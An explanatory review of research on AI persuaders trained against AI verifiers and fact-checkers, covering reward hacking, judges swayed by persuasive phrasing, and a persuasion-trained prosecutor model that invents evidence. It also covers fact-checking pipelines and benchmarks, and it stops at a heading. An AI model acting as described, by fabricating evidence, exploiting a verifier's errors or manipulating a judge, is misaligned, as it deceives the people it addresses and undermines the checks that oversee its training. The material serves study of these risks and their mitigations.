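# AI persuaders and AI fact-checkers trained against each other

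## The persuader, the verifier and the loop between them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write persuasive text and judge whether a text is true. Researchers have begun to train these two abilities against each other. The persuader is a model optimised to make a reader or another model accept a claim, whether or not it is true. The verifier is a model that judges whether a claim or an answer is correct. A verifier for public claims is called a fact-checker, and it usually looks up evidence before it answers.

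It matters whether the persuader or the verifier wins, most obviously because of misinformation, but also because AI developers use verifiers to train other models, with the verdict as the reward. If a model can persuade the verifier to rule in its favor, training makes it more persuasive, whether or not its work improves.

### One false claim, followed round the loop

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, start from the true claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020, matching a five-decade low. They change only the figure, to "six percent", and give the verifier the altered claim with a US Bureau of Labor Statistics passage that puts the rate at 3.5 percent. An off-the-shelf language model acting as the verifier still calls the altered claim true.

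Aarnes and Setty made that change themselves, but a persuader could do it instead. It might write eight versions of the false claim, including one with "six percent", one with "roughly six percent" and one that credits an unnamed official. The verifier gives a verdict on each. A training program turns the verdicts into numbers, say 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and adjusts the persuader to write more like the accepted versions. Then the process repeats.

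The same verdicts can train the verifier, but only if somebody knows the right answer, called the ground truth, which here is 3.5%. The persuader can improve using the verdicts alone.

This kind of training is reinforcement learning (RL): a model tries outputs, and the training program shifts it towards those that earned more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, stresses the difference from learning by imitation. The model produces its own training material, so that material drifts towards whatever the reward pays for. In one standard recipe, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, describe, the program compares each output with others written for the same prompt:

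advantage = (reward of this output − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the verifier accepts two of the eight versions, those two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If it rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the persuader learns nothing from the round. The persuader therefore learns only when the verifier accepts some versions and rejects others.

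### Who gets to learn

In the simplest arrangement, only the persuader learns and the verifier stays frozen. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, a setting in which they could compute exactly which reasons counted. One of their frozen verifiers checked whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision but could not detect irrelevant ones, so the model learned to add them. Late in training it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through the verifier's errors rather than through correct work.

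Other experiments leave out the persuader and retrain the verifier on a fixed set of falsehoods. Aarnes and Setty did this with six kinds of altered figure, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on all six caught 97.7% of true claims that they had made false. The verifier did worse on some kinds that were missing from its training. When they omitted figures written as words, such as "six percent", it caught only 62% of those. When they omitted figures blanked out with # signs, it caught 13%, but a claim with its figure blanked out is arguably not false, so the 62% is more informative. Omitting figures hedged with "about" made almost no difference. Training of this sort helps the verifier catch alterations similar to those it has seen, but a persuader can try less similar ones.

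The remaining arrangement updates both sides in turn, so the verifier is co-trained. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (2025), a writer model revises a fake story to remove the mistakes a detector has exposed, and the detector then revises its own approach. Both models update their written instructions while their weights stay fixed.

Co-training raises the problem of ground truth, because somebody has to label the new material. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a promising approach for reasoning problems, in which one model plays both parts and uses its most frequent answer as a stand-in for the truth. A better verifier filters out more of the model's mistakes, which gives both parts cleaner material to learn from. *False Frontiers* (2026) shows how this can go wrong in search agents that make up their own training questions. As the reward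 rose, the two parts agreed on a wrong answer in more cases, even though they were not opponents and no deception was involved. Having each question scored by a model that had never trained on answers from the same source improved accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

### Tracking the truth

A verifier tracks the truth if its verdict changes when the facts change and stays the same when only the wording changes. The idea has a philosophical precedent in Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these conditions variance and adherence. Someone who concludes from tea leaves that the cat is on the mat may well be right, but does not know it, because they would have believed it even if the cat were in the garden.

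Most epistemologists now reject this as a condition on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. It implies, for instance, that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. That objection has little bearing on a test for software. A fact-checker doesn't have to rule out deceiving demons, and an engineer can change the fact and query the verifier again, which a philosopher can't do with a human believer.

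*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) built a dataset for this purpose from revisions to Wikipedia, pairing two versions of a sentence so that one supports a claim and the other does not. In one such test, Aarnes and Setty trained a verifier on unaltered claims only. It got 96% of the true claims right, but only 9% after they changed the figures to make those claims false, a weakness that ordinary accuracy had not revealed.

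Another way to test a verifier is to remove its evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences behind it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A verifier that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". Off-the-shelf models often kept their verdict and cited some other sentence, or none. They were answering from memory, which is fine for well-known facts such as where a famous rock band was formed, but doesn't help with recent ones such as last month's unemployment figure.

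The results on rewording are more encouraging. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 verifiers on claims about scientific tables and figures that a language model had polished. Accuracy mostly held, but a more cautious tone made every verifier more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of that is reasonable, since "about 9.4%" is harder to refute than "9.4%". However, the rewriting model was only polishing prose and received no verdicts to learn from.

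People often mistake two other skills for truth-tracking. One is recognising machine-written text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, had a news-writing model called Grover answer questions about CNN articles and labelled the answers true or false by hand. A trained detector could tell Grover's answers from human ones 83% of the time, but could tell Grover's true answers from its false ones only 71% of the time, and 62% on short answers. A volunteer who could look things up scored 0.84 on F1, a measure lowered by both missed fakes and false alarms, while one who could not scored 0.68. With only one person in each condition, the size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense because a model writes in much the same style whether or not what it writes is true.

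The other skill is spotting a suspicious style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which features of style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but fake from real news badly (0.46). Style is also the easiest thing for a persuader to change. Rewriting fake news in the style of a reputable outlet cut some detectors' F1 by up to 38%. Detectors also flagged real news as fake after a language model paraphrased it.

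### Misses and false alarms

A verifier can make two kinds of error: a miss, where it accepts a false claim, and a false alarm, where it marks a true claim as false. A verifier that calls every claim false has no misses but is useless, though it would score very well on a test made up mostly of false claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined the verdicts of 39 fact-checking organisations on 115,952 claims and found that they had rated 8% true, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. A program that always answered "not true" would therefore agree with the fact-checkers on 92% of the claims. Users of the chatbot Grok choose differently, and Grok judged 51.4% of the posts they asked about to be true. If those verdicts are right, the same program would be wrong on about half of the posts.

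Less extreme versions of this are easy to produce by accident. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave AI assistants false notices that asked for payments, passwords or schedule changes, alongside legitimate ones. A simple warning about misinformation cut the rate of harmful actions by one model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests the model carried out from 89% to 48%. Reporting only the fall in harmful actions would have made general distrust look like better detection. In a separate test, where models only rated how credible a text was, even an unrelated message made one model more suspicious of both kinds of text and barely changed its ability to tell them apart.

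Misses (false claims the verifier accepts) and false alarms affect a persuader's training very differently, because the persuader is rewarded for misses. Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage, for the same amount of error, as verifiers that scored too harshly. The ordering held when they repeated the work, but the size of the gap remained uncertain. A fair comparison of verifiers therefore requires setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flags the same share of true claims, say 5%, and then counting the misses.

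### What keeping pace means

A verifier keeps pace with the persuader if, at a fixed rate of false alarms, its errors on the persuader's best output do not grow as both continue training. The test uses the best output because a persuader has no reason to send its average work. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, says developers usually measure a verifier on output that nobody optimised against it, which makes the verifier look better than it is. The survey recommends scoring everything twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel the model has never encountered. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to test on the best outputs. When a reward is wrong about the highest-scoring outputs, results can look acceptable under light optimisation and then collapse under heavy optimisation.

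That suggests measuring instead how much optimisation it takes to find an exploit. Researchers can count training steps, or measure how far the model has moved from where it started. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier each of the trained model's outputs has become, then average over those outputs. If every output has become ten times likelier, the distance is ln 10, about 2.3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which true reward rose roughly with the square root of this distance and then declined. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, and with a better verifier it occurs at a greater distance.

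The verifier's error rate is not the only thing that determines how soon the exploit turns up. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python", and a model trained against it fell from 85.6% correct answers to 0.6%. An error that was triggered only half the time went unexploited because it yielded too little reward.

The most direct measure compares the verifier's verdicts with the correct answers throughout training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses it to define reward hacking as a rise, between two points in training, in the share of outputs the verifier accepts while the share that is correct falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions showed this pattern within 30 steps. Its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 and its answers sounded more lawyerly, but its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%.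 This measure requires someone to know the correct answers, which is why so much of the evidence comes from mathematics, code and staged cases.

When the verifier is trained alongside the persuader, even a steady score is hard to interpret. Research on competitive evolution, where two populations of programs adapt to each other, has long faced this problem. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) explains that a flat score can mean that neither side is improving or that both are. The remedy is to play each generation against past and future opponents. The two sides can also cycle through the same strategies. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a poker experiment that added a few hand-written players that never changed, so that the others could be measured against them.

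### Why the verifier should win, and why it should lose

The case for the verifier is that falsehood is harder to defend than truth. "Six percent" contradicts both the Bureau's figure and the "five-decade low" in the same sentence. Each detail a persuader adds gives the verifier another claim to check, and the verifier needs only one contradiction. Training by debate, in which a second model points out flaws to the judge, is based on this hope. In the blog post *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes some comfort from studies suggesting that models persuade best with facts and evidence. If so, training for persuasion might even push models towards the truth. Some evidence also suggests that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Li and colleagues found that a model's checks on its own mathematics improved the answers it trained on by more than 5 percentage points where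 it was least sure, though the advantage disappeared elsewhere.

The persuader, however, chooses which claims to argue. It can pick claims on which there is little evidence, and it can select true facts that mislead. Stafford's own pessimistic scenario is an arms race in which each side gathers facts and makes up the ones it cannot find. The persuader also moves last, so it can privately test a thousand versions on a frozen verifier and publish the one that passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an optimiser moves towards cases where the judge's verdict differs from the truth, because the score is easiest to raise there.

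Persuaders can sway verifiers even without having trained against them. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all four judge models gave mathematics solutions higher marks after the experimenters added persuasive phrases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges decided legal cases argued by other models, and the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The mathematics result is more worrying because persuasive phrases don't make a solution more correct, whereas a good argument should influence a legal decision.

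The optimistic expectation assumes that the verifier can access a record the persuader did not write. The pessimistic one assumes that the verifier's mistakes persist long enough for the persuader to find them.

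## What training for persuasion does to a model

Researchers have mostly tested persuaders on people, or on language models standing in for people, and less often on fact-checkers. A fact-checker would still have to deal with the kind of text these persuaders write, so it matters how optimising a model to persuade changes its writing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model was instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with that stance on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group. A model with web search then rated the accuracy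 of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so the accuracy figures are probably reliable on average, though not necessarily for individual claims.

### Prompts, drafts and examples

The easiest way to make a model persuasive is to prompt it to be. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts, several of them based on theories of persuasion such as storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt asked for lots of high-quality facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But this prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the facts prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

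A more elaborate method is to write several drafts and send the best one. The researchers built a reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would change their mind. At each turn the persuader wrote 12 or more replies, and the program sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method did not train the persuader itself, but it added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models and cut the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller of the two, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with or ahead of a commercial GPT-4o from the previous summer. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts are so alike that picking the best one makes little difference.

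Accuracy fell when the researchers selected for the effect on the listener, but not when they used ordinary fine-tuning to train the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. With fine-tuning, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and persuasiveness didn't measurably change. So training on persuasive writing does not by itself make a model less truthful.

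Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got the opposite result on persuasion. Among 835 Americans who read short arguments, fine-tuning the model on persuasive text raised attitude change by 73%. A further round of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. But they started with a model they had just trained on conspiracy websites, which is not hard to improve on, whereas the Llama models in the British experiment could already hold a conversation. They also found that GPT-4's arguments did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of this literature. They didn't measure accuracy. A larger experiment would be needed to show whether imitation can improve a model that is already fairly persuasive.

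A company can also change a model's persuasiveness without announcing that it means to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which probably differ only in their post-training. The newer release was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a model with 100 times the computing power. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer release.

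### More claims, and more false ones

Most of the methods that made models more persuasive in these experiments did so by increasing the number of checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions, or 75% among the commercial models. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point.

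The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training moved people an estimated 15.9 points. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make information up, it was no more persuasive. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their stronger evidence is that, across all the conditions, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Presumably a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

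Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. Across 18,978 conversations, they compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that could show them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts in their messages after the coaching, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

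The AI had been writing replies of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length and speed changed together, their effects can't be separated. But across all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of *accurate* claims.

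People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false, so listeners were not much of a check on inaccuracy. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Rewarding the change of mind

Reinforcement learning changes the persuader itself, unlike picking its best draft, by rewarding it for changing the listener's mind. Doing this with human listeners would be slow and expensive, so researchers use a second language model as the listener.

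*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its set-up on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender who knows the facts chooses what to reveal to a rational receiver. The theory shows how much a persuader can achieve without lying. Suppose 25 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The judge would convict nobody without evidence and 25 people with full evidence. If the prosecutor instead commits to a test that flags every guilty defendant and a third of the innocent ones, it will flag 25 guilty people and 25 innocent people. Each flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 50, despite knowing how the test works and being told nothing false.

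In Cheng and You's version, the listener chooses one of several stances on a claim after reading the persuader's message, and the reward is:

reward = value to the persuader of the stance chosen − value of the stance the listener would have taken anyway

The listener model stays fixed while the persuader trains. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its gains carried over to other listener models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) improves on this by probing the listener's belief during the conversation and rewarding the persuader for the messages that worked as well as for the final outcome. Persuaders trained this way beat those trained on the outcome alone, including against unfamiliar listeners.

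Language models are poor substitutes for human listeners. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared the arguments that models judged would change people's minds with the arguments that actually did, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A persuader trained on such a listener will partly learn what persuades models. That makes it less dangerous to the public than its scores suggest, and possibly more dangerous to an automated fact-checker, which is also a model.

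Some of what a model learns from simulated audiences carries over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using the choices of 20 simulated audience members. Human participants preferred product descriptions from one of the trained models to those from the original model 56% of the time.

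El and Zou also used GPT-4o to check for side effects by flagging deceptive or harmful content. Such content became more common after training in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Some of the increases were large only in relative terms. For example, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The one decrease was in disinformation in the other model's social media posts. Rewarding audience approval seems to make models somewhat less honest in most settings, but these results don't suggest that their honesty collapses.

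### The prosecutor that invented a surveillance video

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did get something like a collapse. Their experiment is especially useful because they knew exactly what evidence the persuader had. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, each with a numbered list of evidence.

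The persuader plays the prosecutor. It sees the whole list and makes three arguments to a juror, played by a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The juror sees the background to the case but not the evidence list, and its instructions say that the prosecutor may leave evidence out but that whatever it reveals is true. After each argument the juror states a probability of guilt between 0 and 1. The reward, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, is:

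reward = probability of guilt after the third argument − probability at the start

The training works as it did for the eight versions of the unemployment claim. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of the cases and tested on the other 100. They prompted the prosecutor to be honest throughout.

A stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and demands overwhelming proof. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters shifted this juror by an average of 0.49, and after 100 training steps it shifted the juror by 0.86. The largest possible shift from 0.1 is 0.9, so the trained prosecutor was moving the juror almost all the way in almost every case. The average shift for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.37 to 0.86.

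Over the same period, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues counted only specific inventions, such as a witness, document or date that appeared nowhere in the evidence. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", although the trial was held no later than 1913. It also misdescribed real evidence and told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Fabrication also increased when the researchers moved the trained models to two other tasks, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

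Making the juror harder to convince led the trained prosecutor to use false information more often. It did so in 73% of games against a neutral juror, who starts at 0.5, and in nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror asked for decisive, corroborated evidence, and the prosecutor made it up. A verifier that demands stronger evidence without checking it may just get more convincing fabrications.

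The same Qwen model played the juror and counted the fabrications. It found them when it had the evidence list and was told to look for inventions, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of its judgments on fabrication and ten other prohibited tactics in a sample of 30 games. As the juror, it had no list, was told to trust the evidence, and convicted, so general ability can't explain the difference.

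### Cruder lies and a worse memory for them

Wei and colleagues tested whether training made the prosecutor a subtler liar. They saved copies of the model before training, halfway through and at the end, and collected 100 fabricated claims from each. They then showed every copy the case evidence and asked it whether each claim was true.

Any given copy of the prosecutor made fewer mistakes on fabrications from late in training than on early ones. The fabrications were therefore getting easier to spot, at least for a fixed checker that was itself a copy of the prosecutor and not an independent fact-checker. But later copies made more mistakes than earlier ones on the same set of fabrications, so the prosecutor was also getting worse at recognising them. It did worse still when the researchers asked it during the trial, in its role as prosecutor, than when they asked it outside the trial.

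The crudeness of the prosecutor's inventions makes sense, because the juror couldn't tell careful ones from careless ones, so the reward didn't favor care. A fact-checker with the evidence list would change that, and a persuader trained against one might well learn to be subtler, but we can't know from this experiment. Asking a persuader whether its claims are true is also a poor safeguard, because the prosecutor's growing confusion suggests it would sometimes answer "yes" in good faith.

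### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was a list of permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt. Before training, this cut the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion one. Fine-tuning on honest arguments written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, cut the number by 45% and 16%, respectively. Both effects faded once training for belief change began. In some games, the prosecutor correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

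Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for every forbidden tactic that the auditing model found, a large penalty given that a prosecutor can gain at most 0.9. After 200 steps, forbidden tactics had fallen by 57% in one model and 55% in the other. Combining the penalty with the honest examples reduced them by 72% and 61%. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) similarly rewards success at the task and penalises deception over a whole conversation.

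The prosecutors gained less persuasiveness when training included the penalty. The belief shift grew by 27% and 26% with the penalty alone, and by 31% and 49% with the honest examples added. The 4-billion-parameter model had gained about 75% when it was trained only to shift the juror's belief. Most of the improvement in behavior was a drop in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe. Inventing and distorting evidence was harder to train away.

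One weakness is that the same auditor set the penalty and measured the result, so a prosecutor that had learned to evade the auditor would appear to have improved. The human review included games from prosecutors partway through penalty training, which is reassuring, but 30 games is a small sample.

Wei and colleagues' most surprising result was that teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabrications left it using forbidden tactics about as often as before. They trained it on its own inventions, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed and real evidence reworded, and it became nearly perfect at recognising the fabrications. Prosecutors trained with the penalty fabricated less without getting much better at spotting fabrications. A model evidently fabricates somewhat less when doing so lowers its reward, but not merely because it can recognise fabrications.

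### Whether the truth persuades better

Training for persuasion might push models towards the truth, but only if true claims are more convincing than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The theories were overwhelmingly false.

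After the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, the model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. People also rated the conspiracy-promoting model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more from it.

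Debunking did have some advantages. It shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the AI promoted the theory. It also had much more effect on what people said they would post on social media. Apparently many people who had come to think a theory might be true still didn't want to say so in public. But Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either side in the average change in belief, which is what a persuader's reward would usually measure.

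The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. False claims made up 5.9% of what it said in favour of conspiracies, down from 22.8%, and it raised belief in them by 4.6 points, less than before. Debunking still lowered belief by about as much as before, 11 points. Promotion became less effective partly because the model no longer tried to promote the theory in 15% of conversations, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did try, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

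This looks inconsistent with the British finding that false claims add nothing. The likely explanation is that most of the British political issues had plenty of true material on both sides, whereas someone arguing that the moon landing was fake soon runs out of true things to say. False claims therefore matter more when the conclusion is false, but even then, making more of them isn't necessarily more persuasive. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. When promoting conspiracies, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and raised belief by 16 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who talked to it.

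Even when instructed to tell the truth, the model raised belief in the conspiracy by 4.6 points. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 5 points. A model can choose suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion, so a fact-checker could approve every sentence and miss the deception.

Correcting the model's false claims worked very well. After the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came immediately, while participants were still paying attention, and with an admission of deceit that a real propagandist would not provide.

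### A claim every 23 seconds

These experiments tested persuaders on people and on jurors with no access to the evidence. Persuasive rewording aimed at fact-checkers, and persuasion training inside debates, where an opponent can reply, may produce different behavior. But the pattern so far is fairly favorable to a fact-checker, because persuaders optimised for belief change tend to make many specific, checkable claims, and a good share of those can be false. A persuader that relied on charm or vague insinuation would give a fact-checker much less to check.

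In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. A human fact-checker could not keep up with that, but software might. Hackenburg and colleagues and Costello and colleagues both checked their transcripts using automated fact-checkers with web search, though only after the conversations had ended. Costello and colleagues checked 95,707 claims this way.

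A persuader that makes more claims also triggers more false alarms. Suppose 30 of the 37 claims are true and the fact-checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, with each mistake independent of the others. It will then flag at least one true claim in nearly four out of five conversations. Readers who look up that claim and find it correct may stop trusting the other flags. A fact-checker facing a trained persuader would therefore need a false-alarm rate much lower than 5%.

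## How automated fact-checkers work and how well they do

An automated fact-checker works through several steps before its verdict and can go wrong at each, so a false-alarm rate well below 5% is hard to reach. Suppose someone posts, "Wow. US unemployment fell to six percent in February 2020, matching a five-decade low. Funny how nobody talks about it." The real figure was 3.5%.

### From a post to a verdict

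The fact-checker starts by choosing what to check. The middle sentence makes a factual claim, while "funny how nobody talks about it" is too vague to look up. The typical error at this step is to skip a claim that doesn't look like one, such as a claim phrased as a question, and later steps can't recover it.

The program then splits the sentence into two claims, that US unemployment was six percent in February 2020 and that this matched a five-decade low. Splitting tends to lose context. If the second claim is reduced to "the rate matched a five-decade low", with no country or date, the search may return an accurate article about Germany.

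The fact-checker then searches for evidence. Some search programs match words, others compare numerical summaries of meaning, and many do both. They often return passages that are on the right topic but don't settle the claim, such as a report on January's unemployment when the claim is about a different period. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on four sets of claims. On claims from the open web, the first five results of the best search method contained only 13% of the evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. That figure understates how well search works, because other web pages may settle the same claim. But when the researchers gave the systems the passages that settle each claim, called gold evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

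The fact-checker then decides whether each passage supports the assertion, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. The error at this step is misreading a passage, as Aarnes and Setty's off-the-shelf model did when it accepted "six percent" even though its evidence included the Bureau's figure of 3.5 percent.

Last, the program gives a verdict with reasons, usually choosing between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". It may decline to decide even when the evidence is sufficient, or give a verdict that contradicts its own reasons. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed up that verdict,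 an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

### What a benchmark score means

The best-known benchmark, FEVER, dates from 2018 and contains about 185,000 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. They then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked the sentences that justified the label. Under FEVER's main score, a program gets credit for a claim only if it gives the right label and finds a complete set of those sentences. FEVEROUS, from 2021, has about 87,000 claims, and its evidence includes cells from Wikipedia tables as well as sentences.

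Claims written from Wikipedia sentences are tidier than the ones people argue about, so AVeriTeC uses 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations (*ClaimCheck*, 2025). For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from the web and chose a verdict, with a fourth option for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) prefers it to FEVER partly because it does more to prevent leaked evidence. With real claims, the original fact-check is often online, where a program can find it and copy the answer, so the researchers restricted their own agents' web searches by date.

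*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that AVeriTeC counts a correct verdict only if the system's evidence also overlaps enough with the annotators' evidence, so a system's score can be lower than its percentage of correct verdicts. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 0.33, according to the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). The organisers' baseline tied for last with 0.20, but it would have come first with 0.50 under the previous year's method of comparing evidence. The winning team wrote that the result surprised them.

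Scores are higher when only the verdicts are counted. *ClaimCheck* introduces a system that runs on a model with only 4 billion parameters. It got 76.4% of AVeriTeC's development claims right, just ahead of an earlier system, HerO, with 75.2%. GPT-4o got 53.2% without any evidence. HerO runs on Llama 3.1, and the 2025 competition allowed only open models that fit on one modest graphics processor and took no more than a minute per claim. These figures don't measure how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

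High scores on one subject don't carry over well to others, either. Usmanova and colleagues found that the best system on biomedical claims, with an F1 of 0.70, scored 0.31 on social media posts about climate. On those posts, models that saw only the claim beat models that looked up evidence. Models can apparently guess many of the labels from the claims' wording, which a persuader could change.

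### Searching more than once

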